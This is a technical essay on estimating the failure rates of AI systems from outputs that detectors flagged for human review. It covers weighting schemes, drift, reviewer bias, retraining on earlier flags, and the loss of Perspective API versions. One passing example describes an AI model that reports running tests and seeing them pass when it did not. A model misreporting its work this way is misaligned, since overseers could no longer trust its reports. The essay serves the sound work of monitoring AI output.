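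When the failure rate itself has changed, the safest remedy is to make a separate own-rule estimate for each period. A team with many batches can fit a trend through those estimates. A team with only two would have to assume how the rate changed, for instance that failures rose by the same factor in every cell. It could then measure that factor in cell A, where it has plenty of data, and apply it to cells B and C. This would fail in the example because failures in cell A did not rise.

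### Changes in the AI system

A new version of the AI system can change both the mix of outputs and their failure rate. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whichever model wrote them, so for that kind of failure a new model only changes how often such text appears. But no team can count outputs at that level of detail, so within a cell the change looks like a new failure rate. Other failures depend on facts outside the text. For example, two models may both write that they ran the tests and the tests passed, when only one of them did.

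If the developer runs both models at the same time, the team can split each cell by model and count each model's outputs separately. If the developer replaces the model on the day the detector changes, the old batch contains nothing from the new model. Own-rule weights still give the right total for each period, but the team cannot tell from them whether a difference comes from the model or from its users. Having each model answer the same conversations, as Sheahan and Carroll did, keeps differences between users from affecting the comparison.

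### Changes in what reviewers call a failure

Both kinds of weight need consistent labels, which a shared column name doesn't guarantee. *Combining Cycles of the Canadian Community Health Survey* (Thomas, 2006) gives an example from a survey of smoking in which a variable kept its name after the question changed. One cycle asked people whether they had tried a nicotine patch to stop smoking, and the next asked whether they had done so in the past 12 months.

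If a team changes its definition of failure, it has to relabel its old data. When the new definition is narrower, reviewers need to reread only the recorded failures (755 in the original two-batch example). A wider definition takes more work, since there may be new failures among the 29,045 items that reviewers passed as harmless. Reviewers could reread a random tenth of those and multiply the weight of any failures they find by ten, but a single new failure from cell D would then count as a thousand. Relabelling is much cheaper when a language model does it. Pinterest relabels old samples from time to time to keep its figures comparable.

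Reviewers' standards can change even when the written definition stays the same. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, although their ability to tell targets from other objects did not measurably change. In some experiments, the share of missed targets rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may overstate the effect.

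Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite. As unethical requests became rarer, participants began to judge innocuous ones unethical, even when they were warned about the effect and paid to resist it. Feedback may explain the difference. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people tended to widen a category when they got no feedback on their answers and to narrow it when they did.

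Changing the selection rule can cause either effect, because it changes how many failures reviewers see. If the two-batch team stopped sampling unflagged outputs in period 2, the share of failures in the reviewers' queue would rise from 2.4% to 8%. Most of these experiments used pictures and far larger differences in frequency, so the effect on people who read AI conversations is hard to predict. A team can measure it by mixing the same already labelled outputs into every batch.

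Reviewers may also rely on the detector's judgment. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to tag quotations from community discussions with themes, and showed some of them tags suggested by a language model. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they strongly shifted which tags people chose. The model also scored higher when graded against those tags. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a weaker effect on a more objective task, where annotators had a slight tendency to leave a model's errors uncorrected. Deciding whether an answer is harmful often takes interpretation, so the larger effect is a concern.

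Suppose that reviewers in the original example, without drift, can see the flags and miss 30% of the failures in unflagged outputs. Those outputs contain 300 failures in period 1 and 200 in period 2, so the own-rule estimates average 910 and 940 instead of 1,000 each. Failures appear to have risen by 3% only because version 2 left fewer of them unflagged. No weighting scheme removes this error, but hiding the scores from reviewers does, as does mixing flagged and unflagged outputs in one queue without marking which is which.

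Statistical guarantees that allow for drift in the data usually do not cover the labels. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a rule for choosing which of an AI system's decisions an expert should check. The rule keeps the share of errors that go unchecked below a chosen limit plus a small remainder, however the data change over time. But the proof assumes that the expert is always correct.

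### Tests before pooling

Comparing the batches' failure rates in cell A, the region that both versions flag, can miss drift that biases the pooled total, because drift within cell A does not cause that bias. Reviewers read 2,000 outputs there in each period, and the difference between the two failure rates has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the test would usually detect a rise from 15% to a little over 18%. In the drift example, nothing has changed in cell A, so the batches pass the test even though the estimate is 192 too high.

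The bias comes from cell C, where period 1 has only 60 reviews and about two failures. At period 2's rate, one would expect four. The difference is statistically significant only if reviewers find no failures, which happens 13% of the time. Comparing the two periods' own-rule totals detects the change only about 14% of the time, because the difference between them averages 200 with a standard deviation of 231.

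Thomas warns survey users that if samples were so small that they needed combining, a test is unlikely to find a significant difference between them, and knowledge of the subject may be a better guide. Working out how much drift the data allow is more informative. Two failures in 60 reviews are compatible with a rate from 0.4% to 11.5%, or between 24 and 690 failures in cell C in period 1. If period 2 had 400, the bias of the pooled estimate could be between −280 and +360. Pooled weights are more precise than own-rule weights because they assume that the batches come from the same population, and those 60 reviews are too few to settle whether they do.

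The team can answer this question by reviewing more outputs from cell C. If it still has period 1's logs, it can use the two saved versions to identify that cell's outputs and review another 540, for a total of 600. A comparison with period 2 would then detect the doubling more than 90% of the time. The new reviews also raise the inclusion probability in that cell from 1% to 10%, which lowers the standard deviation of the own-rule estimate from 231 to 188. Another 540 reviews in cell B in period 2 would lower it to 162, making the estimate as precise as the pooled one without any assumption about drift. This adds less than 4% to the reviewing because cells B and C are small. For period 2, the team can select the extra outputs as they arrive by running version 1 alongside version 2, much as Pinterest does when it replaces a scoring model.

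Regular audits can also catch changes as they happen, but they need enough labels, even when the selector corrects for biased sampling. Zhang and colleagues simulated a stream with 300 hidden subgroups whose true labels changed three times. Their audits oversampled atypical cases, and the selector used the known selection probabilities to correct for this. With at most 100 labels per stream, it returned to the best choice within ten batches after 64% to 80% of the changes, depending on the change. A version with 160 labels and different settings did so after 89% to 93%.

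### Choosing the target period

When there is drift, a failure rate needs a stated period. The sum of the own-rule estimates gives the number of failures over the whole span of the data, even if the rate changed during that time. This total is right for a report on past harm but can mislead as a description of the present. Thomas averages three cycles of the Canadian survey to estimate the share of people in poor health in Nunavut, a thinly populated territory. The latest cycle gave 3.1%, with a standard error equal to 39% of the estimate. The average of all three cycles was 2.3%, with a standard error equal to 20% of the estimate. The average is much more precise, but it describes a five-year period rather than the population at any one time.

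A team that wants to know the system's current failure rate has good reason to use only recent batches, especially after a change of model. In the drift example, this loses little precision overall. Period 2 alone gives an estimate of 1,200 failures with a standard deviation of 148, a relative error of 12%, compared with 10.5% for both periods together. Estimates for individual kinds of failure lose much more precision. In cell B, the period-2 estimate is based on about one failure.

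Discarding old data also wastes effort if nothing has changed. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a selector that gradually discounted its old labels recovered to 68% accuracy after the swap. Without a swap, it was no more accurate than the selector that kept everything, but it collected about 150 labels in the last 50 batches while the other collected none. On a real image stream, a method that monitored for changes was slightly less accurate than keeping everything and used 263 labels instead of 144.

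Different figures can cover different periods. Kish suggests using only the latest year for large groups and for quantities that fluctuate a lot, and an equal average over many years for small groups and stable quantities. For cases in between, he suggests giving more weight to more recent years. *Still rolling* (2002) describes a similar approach in the American Community Survey, which uses annual averages for states and three- or five-year averages for smaller areas. A team with failure data could take its overall rate from the latest batch and its figures for rare kinds of failure from a whole year.

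Partial pooling uses past data to help estimate the current rate. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (Liu, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) does this by fitting a predictive model to the old data and using it as a control variate for the new data, as Kallus and colleagues do. The control variate introduces no bias. Liu and colleagues also adjust the old prediction by a regression on the new data, which adds a small bias that vanishes in large samples. Their method gave narrower intervals in simulated recommendation systems. In the two-batch example it would reduce the variance for period 2 by only about 1%, because failures are so rare.

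To gain more than that, the team has to accept some bias. Take cell B in period 2. The new data give an estimate of 100 failures with a standard deviation of 100, and the period-1 data give 100 with a standard deviation of 14. Suppose the true number changed by $d$ between the periods. If the new estimate gets weight $\alpha$ and the old one $1-\alpha$, the mean square error is

$$\alpha^2 \cdot 100^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\,(14^2 + d^2).$$

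For a change of 30 failures, the best $\alpha$ is about 0.1, and the error falls from 100 to 31. That would reduce the error for all of period 2 from 148 to 114. For a change of 200, the best $\alpha$ is 0.8 and the error is 90, so borrowing hardly helps.

The two batches can't be used to estimate $d$, because period 2 has only one failure in the cell being compared. A team with a long series of batches can estimate $d$ from how much failure rates usually change between batches. Otherwise the team has to choose $d$ by judgement, and Liu and colleagues point out that the pace of change is usually unknown. They also found that even a short window of past data can bias an estimate enough to make its confidence interval invalid. A team that borrows from old batches should therefore publish the result for several values of $d$, including one large enough that the old data have little effect.

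## When each detector is trained on what earlier ones flagged

Training version 2 on the labels from batch 1 violates the last premise of pooled weighting, because the pooled weight of a batch-1 item then depends partly on that item's own label. Own-rule weighting avoids this because it weights a batch-1 item using only the first rule.

### A minimal case

Suppose half of all outputs are failures and each of two periods produces one output. Reviewers always read the first output. They read the second with probability 1 if the first is a failure and 0.1 otherwise. The pooled estimate of the failure rate is the number of failures found divided by $\pi_1+\pi_2$, which is 2 if the first output is a failure and 1.1 otherwise.

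| First output | Probability | Average own-rule estimate | Average pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.5 | (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 | (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 |
| No failure | 0.5 | (0 + 0.1 × 0.5/0.1)/2 = 0.25 | (0 + 0.1 × 0.5)/1.1 = 0.05 |
| Overall | | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The whole shortfall comes from the first output. If the team had picked the second rule by tossing a coin, a failure in the first position would be divided by 2 half of the time and by 1.1 the other half, and the pooled estimate would average 0.50. Here the team always divides that failure by 2. The smaller denominator comes up only when the first output is harmless and there is nothing to divide. In symbols, the bias is

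$$\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(y_1, \frac{1}{\pi_1+\pi_2}\right) = 0.25 - 0.5\times 0.705 \approx -0.10.$$

The bias is negative whenever finding a failure makes reviewers more likely to read similar outputs later, and training a detector on failures is meant to have this effect. A team that stops looking for a kind of failure once it has enough examples would get a positive bias. Swapping the two probabilities in the minimal case gives an average pooled estimate of 0.60.

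Larger batches reduce the bias. Suppose each period produces $n$ outputs, and reviewers read the second batch at a rate of 0.1 plus 0.9 times the share of failures in the first. The case above is $n=1$. The pooled estimate averages 0.490 with $n=10$ and 0.499 with $n=100$. A single label changes the second batch's reading rate by only $0.9/n$, so it has little effect on its own denominator. The bias shrinks as $1/n$, while random error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

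### Why own-rule weights stay unbiased

The earlier argument that retraining leaves the period-2 estimate unbiased extends to any number of batches. If $\mathcal H_{k-1}$ stands for everything the team knew before it drew batch $k$, then

$$E\big[\hat T_k - T_k \mid \mathcal H_{k-1}\big] = 0.$$

A running total of such errors is a martingale. It behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where no betting system based on past rounds can change the expected winnings from zero. Retraining the detector on earlier flags is like choosing bets based on past rounds, so it also leaves the expected total error at zero. This argument fails for pooled weights because the weight of a batch-1 item isn't fixed until the last detector exists.

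Thijssen and Kappen (2016), in *Consistent Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling and Controlled Diffusions*, used the martingale property to prove that own-rule estimates are consistent, meaning that they converge to the true value as data accumulate. The proof holds for any batch sizes and any way of adapting the rules, provided the weighted values are not too spread out. Specifically, for some $r>1$, the average of their $r$-th powers must stay below a common fixed limit.

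Thijssen and Kappen show with an example why the bound is needed. Their sampling distributions move steadily away from the region that matters. Every weighted value still has the correct expected value, 0.71, yet the estimate tends to zero. A team that halved the review rate for unflagged outputs at every retraining would have a similar problem. Starting from 1%, the rate would fall to about 0.001% after ten retrainings, and a cell-D failure would have a weight of about 100,000. Reviewers would find such a failure about once every thousand periods, so the estimate would nearly always leave cell D out. An audit sample at a fixed rate satisfies the condition by capping the weights.

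### The bias in the two-batch example

In period 1, reviewers find on average two of the cell-C failures, all of them in the random sample of unflagged outputs. Suppose that version 2 learns to flag cell C only if reviewers found at least $c$ such failures, and that nothing else changes. The pooled weight in cell C is then 3.92 if version 2 has learned and 100 if it hasn't. If $X$ is the number of cell-C failures found in period 1, a Poisson count with mean 2, the bias is

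$$-(100-3.92)\times 2 \times P(X = c-1).$$

With $c=1$ the pooled estimate for cell C averages 374 failures instead of 400. The worst cases are $c=2$ and $c=3$, where it averages 348. That is 13% too low for the cell but only 2.6% too low for the total of 2,000.

Pooled weights are still more accurate here. With $c=2$, the root mean square error of the total is 201 with pooled weights, including the bias, and 247 with own-rule weights. Both errors are larger than before because version 2 fails to learn about cell C 41% of the time.

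With ten times the traffic, reviewers would find 20 cell-C failures on average. They would almost never find none, so the bias with $c=1$ would nearly vanish. A cut-off near 20 would still lower the estimate for the cell by about 4%, since one or two labels could decide whether version 2 learned to flag it. The bias therefore depends on both batch size and how many labels of a given kind influenced the next rule. In the Ash audit, the team raised its threshold because there were too many false alarms across hundreds of flags, so no single label can have mattered much.

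### Adaptive multiple importance sampling

Simulation researchers met this problem when they used earlier draws to choose each new sampling distribution. *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (Cornuet, Marin and colleagues, 2009) proposed an algorithm that draws a batch, weights it, and fits a new sampling distribution to the weighted draws, for instance by matching their mean and spread. The algorithm draws the next batch from this new distribution, then recomputes the weights of all draws so far with the balance heuristic, which *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) describes as nearly optimal in variance.

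Cornuet and colleagues compared the algorithm with one that adapts in the same way but uses own-rule weights, testing both on a banana-shaped distribution in 5, 10 and 20 dimensions. The pooled version had the lower mean square error in all 18 comparisons, though each was based on only ten runs. In 20 dimensions, its mean square error for the average of the first coordinate was about a quarter of the other algorithm's.

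They also explained why they could not show that the method converges. Each draw influences the later distributions, so given those distributions, the draw no longer follows the distribution that produced it. This makes the estimator biased, and they found the bias too intricate to track. Liu and Chua (2026), in *Parallel adaptive reweighting importance sampling for Bayesian astrophysics*, say that summing over all past distributions ensures an unbiased estimate. That is correct when the distributions are fixed in advance, but the minimal case above is a counterexample when they adapt. Liu and Chua note that nobody has proved consistency for their method, which adds one draw at a time, but they expect it to hold because their weights are bounded.

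Cornuet and colleagues' simple remedy is to choose the distributions with a separate set of simulations. A team with failure data could train each new detector version on a random half of the reviewed items and use the other half for the estimate. In the two-batch example, splitting batch 1 this way raises the standard deviation from 157 to 182, even when version 2 learns to flag cell C. The split adds more variance than the squared bias it removes, and version 2 gets only half as many training labels.

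Marin, Pudlo and Sedki (2014), in *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, proved consistency for a modified algorithm. It fits each new distribution to the latest batch alone, with own-rule weights, and applies pooled weights only once, at the end. The number of batches goes to infinity, and the batch sizes $N_t$ must grow fast enough that

$$\sum_t \frac{1}{N_t} < \infty.$$

Batches of 100, 200, 300 and so on grow too slowly for this, while batches of 100, 400, 900 and so on grow fast enough. The proof also requires that the best sampling distribution can be written as an average of a known function over the target, and that certain variances are finite. Under these conditions, the fitted distributions converge to the best one and the pooled denominators also converge, so a single draw eventually has no influence on its own weight. The theorem establishes consistency,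 but estimates from any finite sample may still be biased.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) added a convergence rate in *Enhanced convergence rates of Adaptive Importance Sampling with recycling schemes*. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the root mean square error of the modified algorithm, including bias, shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the average batch size.

Failure datasets rarely meet these conditions. A team has perhaps five or ten batches, their sizes depend on how many reviewers are available, and a new base model or policy can change the detector abruptly. These changes don't bias pooled weights by themselves, since they don't come from the labels, but they keep the rules from stabilizing. The theorems support the general expectation that the bias is small when batches are large. For a particular dataset, a better check is to compare the pooled estimate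 with the one from own-rule weights, which is unbiased, though in the two-batch example its noise would hide a bias of 52 failures.

### Discarding early batches

With own-rule weights, the large weights from a poor early detector stay in the total forever. Thijssen and Kappen propose dropping the earliest batches and using own-rule weights for the rest. Their consistency proof still holds if the cut-off does not depend on the data, for example if the program always keeps the latest half of the batches. They also tried choosing the cut-off that gave the largest effective sample size. This performed almost as well as pooled weights in their simulations, but it has no guarantee because the same draws determine both the cut-off and the estimate. For failure data, discarding batches also requires assuming that there is no drift.

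The main advantage of discarding is that it saves computing time. Pooled weights require a score for every item under every rule, so with $K$ batches of $M$ items the work grows as $K^2M$ instead of $KM$. When Thijssen and Kappen used 200 draws and changed the rule after each one, 100 runs took 780 seconds with pooled weights and 7.9 seconds with discarding. A team with 20 batches of 15,000 reviewed items would need 6 million scores for pooled weights. A small classifier could compute these quickly, but a language-model judge that scores each item several times could take much longer.

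### Confidence intervals from adaptively collected data

An unbiased estimate does not guarantee a valid confidence interval. The usual 95% interval assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution, but when the rules depend on earlier labels, the precision of later batches also depends on those labels. In the two-batch example, the own-rule estimate for period 2 has a standard deviation of 147 if version 2 learned to flag cell C and 203 if it didn't, so over all possible outcomes the estimate follows a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one.

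Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, handle this with a second set of weights. They start from an estimator that combines inverse-probability weights with a predictive model, then reweight its terms to control how much each contributes to the variance. The resulting statistic is approximately normal in large samples, and in their numerical experiments the intervals compared well with existing methods on both coverage and width. Like inverse-variance weighting, this method changes how much each batch counts, so it estimates the overall failure rate correctly only if the batches share the same rate. It also cannot make up for a shortage of failures.

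### Buying labels in waves

Yue and Vance, whose relabelling test is described in the first section, built Threadsafe, a procedure that chooses comments for human labelling in waves. They use it to measure patterns in online conversations, such as whether toxicity rises with reply depth. In a large set of news comments, toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points per level according to Claude Haiku's labels, but falls by 0.12 points according to human labels.

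Yue and Vance first spend a tenth of the labelling budget on a pilot sample. They divide the remaining comments at random into four pools, one for each wave. Before each wave, they fit a model to all the labels bought so far and use it to predict the label of every comment in the next pool. Comments that could move the estimate a lot, and whose labels the model is unsure about, get a higher chance of selection. At least a tenth of each wave is a uniform random sample. If $p_{ji}$ is the prediction for comment $i$ in wave $j$, $Z_i$ is its human label and $b_i$ is its weight in the quantity of interest, the estimate is

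$$\hat t = \sum_{\text{pilot}} b_i Z_i + \sum_{j=1}^{4}\left[\sum_{i\in F_j} b_i\,p_{ji} + \sum_{i\in S_j}\frac{b_i\,(Z_i-p_{ji})}{\pi_{ji}}\right],$$

where $F_j$ is the pool and $S_j$ the sample drawn from it. Each correction uses the probability from its own wave. Yue and Vance prove that the estimate of any such total is exactly unbiased, even if the language model that guides the sampling knows the human labels and tries to mislead the audit. The proof is the martingale argument again: everything bought before wave $j$ is fixed, and each comment in the pool then has a known, positive chance of selection.

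They tested the intervals in simulated audits of datasets where every comment already had a human label. Two of the rival methods, prediction-powered inference (PPI++) and design-based supervised learning (DSL), correct a model's predictions with a uniform random sample. Active inference is more likely to sample comments that the language model is uncertain about.

| Method | Average coverage, 250 labels | Lowest coverage, 250 labels | Width of Threadsafe's interval relative to this method's, 1,000–8,000 labels |
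|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 94.9% | 92% | |
| Active inference | 94.4% | 85% | 0.81 |
| DSL | 93.1% | 79% | 0.75 |
| PPI++ | 89.1% | 55% | 0.63 |
| Uniform sample, no predictions | 90.3% | 59% | 0.51 |

Using more waves helped most when labels were scarce. With one wave instead of four, the intervals were 30% wider at 250 labels but only 5% wider at 8,000. A thousand labels were typically enough to rule out Haiku's rising pattern. The intervals also had the right coverage for the plain share of toxic comments, which corresponds to a failure rate. But between 7.5% and 43% of the comments in these datasets were positive, so the result may not carry over to a failure rate of 0.1%.

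Yue and Vance also derive the best selection probabilities for a model that is already known. For a simple count of failures, they are proportional to $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, where $p_i$ is the chance that output $i$ fails. In period 2 of the two-batch example, a team that ran both versions and knew the failure rates would review about 40% of cell A, 14% of cell B, 20% of cell C and 1.1% of cell D. With the same 14,900 reviews, the standard deviation of the own-rule estimate would fall from 147 to 109. The team would have to guess the failure rates from batch 1, but wrong guesses would only make the estimate noisier.

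In the relabelling test, 2.4% of flags changed, which shifted Haiku's measured rise with reply depth by only 0.02 percentage points per level. Such changes don't affect own-rule weights if the team stores each probability when it draws the sample. With pooled weights, a judge whose output changes on a rerun adds error to the denominators.

### Training the next detector on the pooled data

The same weights can correct the data on which the team trains the next detector. Let $\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i)$ be the loss of a detector with parameters $\theta$ on a reviewed item. The weighted average loss is

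$$\hat L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k\sum_{i\in S_k}\frac{\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i)}{\pi_k(i)}.$$

For any fixed $\theta$, this is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over all traffic, by the same proof as for the failure count. *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) calls it unrealistic to assume the weights are known and estimates them instead, but a team that set its own sampling rates knows them.

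He, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers*, studied how far such an estimate can be from the truth when the data come from several logging policies. For the plain average of own-rule terms, they show that with probability at least $1-\eta$ the true loss of a new policy exceeds the estimate by no more than

$$\frac{2LM\log(1/\eta)}{3n} + L\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_j n_j d_j\log(1/\eta)}{n^2}}.$$

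Here $L$ is the largest possible loss, $M$ is an upper limit on the weights, $n_j$ is the number of items from policy $j$, and $n$ is the total number of items. $d_j$ is the average weight on the new policy's choices when the weights are computed from policy $j$'s probabilities. He et al. then train the new policy under a limit on these average weights, which keeps it close to the old policies. A detector does not need that limit because its training weights depend only on the old selection rules.

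The average weight indicates how useful the pooled data are for training. In each period of the two-batch example, the average of $1/\pi$ over all traffic is 99. In the worst case, the 14,900 reviews therefore estimate the average loss only as precisely as about 10,100 randomly chosen outputs would, roughly the size of the 1% random sample they contain. The more the detector's losses are concentrated in the flagged cells, the more the extra reviews of flagged outputs improve this precision.

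He and colleagues treat the logging policies as fixed. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) extends such guarantees to rules that depend on earlier outcomes, again with known weights, and covers data in which random exploration becomes rarer over time. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) obtains a related result by writing the loss in terms of each observation's distribution given the data before it, and this step is what makes own-rule weights work. Both 2021 papers support training with own-rule weights when each detector is trained on labels from the previous one.

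However, weighting does not always produce a better model. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) derives two unbiased estimates of the loss for training items that a model has helped to choose, one of which has lower variance. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains why correcting the bias this way may not help. Choosing difficult items makes the average loss look too high, while overfitting makes it look too low. In a model that overfits heavily, the two errors partly cancel, and removing only the first can leave the model no better. A team should therefore compare weighted and unweighted training on a held-out audit sample. The weights are still necessary for estimating the failure rate.

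### How unweighted retraining can narrow what later versions find

Cell C contains 20% of the failures in period 1, but only 2 of the 353 failures that reviewers find in the first batch, or 0.6%, because version 1 did not flag it. A detector with limited capacity that trains on the unweighted batch can barely reduce its loss by learning to recognise those failures. If version 2 does not flag cell C either, the second batch will again contain about two of its failures, and learning to recognise them will reduce version 3's loss by little more. Own-rule weights restore cell C's 20% share in the training loss, but that share then depends on two items.

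The problem is worse if reviewers read only flagged outputs. The first batch then contains only cells A and B, with failure rates of 15% and 1.7%. A team trying to cut false alarms might train version 2 to flag only cell A. Precision would rise from 7% to 15%, which would look like progress, but recall would fall from 70% to 60%. From then on, every new label would come from cell A. If the failure rate in cell B later rose, later batches would contain no evidence of it, and reweighting them could not correct for this.

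Adaptive simulations can have the same problem. Cornuet and colleagues warn that adaptation concentrates on regions the program has already visited, which makes a poor first sample hard to recover from. In the banana-shaped test, they drew half their 200,000 points before the first adaptation. Yue and Vance found a milder form of the problem in their audits. A model fitted to a few hundred labels can be wrongly confident about some comments and almost stop sampling them, so they pull each prediction towards one half according to how uncertain the fit is. Without this adjustment, the intervals were about as narrow, but the lowest coverage in any setting fell from 91.6% to 86.2%.

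A team with failure data can take equivalent precautions by reviewing a large random sample before the first retraining and keeping a fixed audit rate afterwards. The large sample gives version 2 more than two examples from cell C. Raising the review rate for unflagged outputs from 1% to 3% in period 1 alone would require 19,800 extra reviews. It would supply about six examples and reduce the chance of finding none from 14% to 0.2%.

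## Batches whose selection rule was never recorded

The corrections in the previous sections all divide by inclusion probabilities that the team recorded or can recompute, but many failure datasets contain only texts and labels. The missing part of the record determines what a team can still estimate from these datasets.

Losing the batch labels or the relative batch volumes does little harm by itself. A team that knows its selection rules can compute pooled weights without the labels, and if the rules overlap, it can recover the relative volumes from the reviewed items. Losing a threshold is more serious, though the threshold is sometimes recoverable. If the detector is gone, nobody can work out which outputs it would have flagged. The team then has to estimate the inclusion probabilities, bound them, or find an estimate that does not use them.

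### The bias from assuming the wrong rule

Suppose the team divides by an assumed probability $\tilde\pi(x)$ when the true average inclusion probability is $\bar\pi(x)$. If there are $F(x)$ failures of kind $x$, reviewers find $F(x)\bar\pi(x)$ of them on average, and the team counts each one $1/\tilde\pi(x)$ times. The estimate therefore averages

$$E[\hat T] = \sum_x F(x)\,\frac{\bar\pi(x)}{\tilde\pi(x)}.$$

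In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues derived an equivalent formula for film ratings. These ratings are a biased sample because people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like.

In the two-batch example, suppose only version 2 survives, and an analyst assumes that its rule selected everything in the pool.

| Cell | True failures | True average probability | Assumed probability | Ratio | Average estimate |
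|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1,200 |
| B | 200 | 0.255 | 0.01 | 25.5 | 5,100 |
| C | 400 | 0.255 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 204 |
| D | 200 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 200 |
| Total | 2,000 | | | | 6,704 |

The estimate is more than three times too high, and most of it comes from cell B. Reviewers found about 50 cell-B failures in period 1 because version 1 flagged them, and the analyst counts each one a hundred times. If the analyst assumed version 1's rule instead, the estimate would be 11,702.

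Assuming too low a selection probability is the more dangerous error, because it can multiply the failures of that kind many times over in the estimate. Assuming too high a probability can at worst leave them out. An analyst who cannot tell which of several rules selected an item can therefore use the highest probability that any of them gives it. In the example, that is 0.5 for everything either version flags. The resulting estimate averages 1,706, which is too low but is a valid lower limit on average.

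Random errors in the probabilities also push the estimate up. If an estimated probability is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the true value, it is right on average, but the failure's weight averages a third too high.

If a traffic count survives, the analyst can use it as a partial check. The weights of all reviewed items, including the harmless ones, should add up to roughly the number of outputs screened. If the analyst assumes that version 2 selected everything, the weights add up to about 2,288,000 instead of 2,000,000. Chance would rarely move the sum by more than 30,000, so the analyst would know that something was wrong. Dividing by the summed weights instead of the traffic count would hide the problem and give a failure rate of 0.29%.

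### The Perspective API

Users of Google's Perspective API can no longer access old versions of the detector. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service. Its developer, the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, retrained the model without version numbers or a change log. Jigsaw announced some updates to a mailing group but said it could not announce them all.

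Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how changes to Perspective, a toxicity detector, affected scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing whether language models produce toxic text. The dataset's creators used Perspective scores to choose about 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the score range, and split each into a prompt and a continuation. By the scores published in 2020, 21,744 prompts were toxic, meaning they scored above 0.5. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023, only 11,676 were toxic, a fall of 46%.

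After the retraining, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, so no change of threshold could turn one set of flags into the other. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, while the score for an obscene prompt rose from 0.11 to 0.89.

The new scores also obscure how the creators drew the sample. The four score ranges that originally held 25,000 sentences each now hold 48,600, 25,796, 19,719 and 5,228. An analyst who knew the creators had sampled by score but had only the 2023 scores would put many sentences in the wrong range and give them the wrong inclusion probability.

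Rankings that mix detector versions are also unreliable. The HELM benchmark, which adds new language models over time, kept the toxicity results from when each model was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. Results on the main toxicity measure changed for 13 of the 37 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same.

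According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate directly to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to regenerate even the current scores. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026. They stored the time of every query because the service does not report a model version. Researchers can use the archive as a fixed reference for those texts, but they cannot use it to determine what a 2021 version would have flagged in someone else's traffic.

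Hartmann and colleagues also note that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation did not mention. A team that used the service as a detector therefore had an unrecorded filter in its selection rule. The detector could not respond to harmful content after that point.

Teams that rent a detector can find out when it changes, although they can't recover the old version this way. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A team that collects failures could rescore such a set every day and start a new batch whenever the scores change.

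### Recovering a lost threshold

If the team stored the detector's original scores, it can often estimate the threshold from the reviewed items. Every flagged item scored at or above the threshold, so the lowest reviewed score is close to it. On average, only one unread flag scores below the lowest one read when reviewers read a random half of the flags, and about nine do when they read a random tenth.

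Audit items complicate this because they can have any score. If the team did not mark them, it can look for the score at which reviewed items suddenly become more common. In the two-batch example, the review rate rises from 1% to 50% at the threshold, so the jump is easy to see. A team that lowered its threshold for one week and then raised it again also needs dates, because the lowest score overall would give only that week's threshold.

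Scores from a later version of the detector cannot replace the originals. In RealToxicityPrompts, thousands of sentences that originally scored above 0.75 now score below it, so the lowest new score in that group is almost useless for estimating the original threshold.

A team that recovers the threshold still does not know what share of the flagged outputs reviewers read. To calculate that share, the team also needs the number of outputs that scored above the threshold, which must come from the traffic logs or a count made at the time.

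### Estimating inclusion probabilities from the traffic logs

A team that still has its logs can estimate the inclusion probabilities without the detectors. It labels every logged output as reviewed or not reviewed, then fits a model that predicts that label from the output's features.

In *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) analyzed about a month of logs from an advertising company without being told how its system chose ads. If a system always shows one ad on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the visitors are alike and equally numerous on both days, the combined logs look as if the system had tossed a coin between the two ads. How often each ad appeared on a page then estimates the average policy over the whole period.

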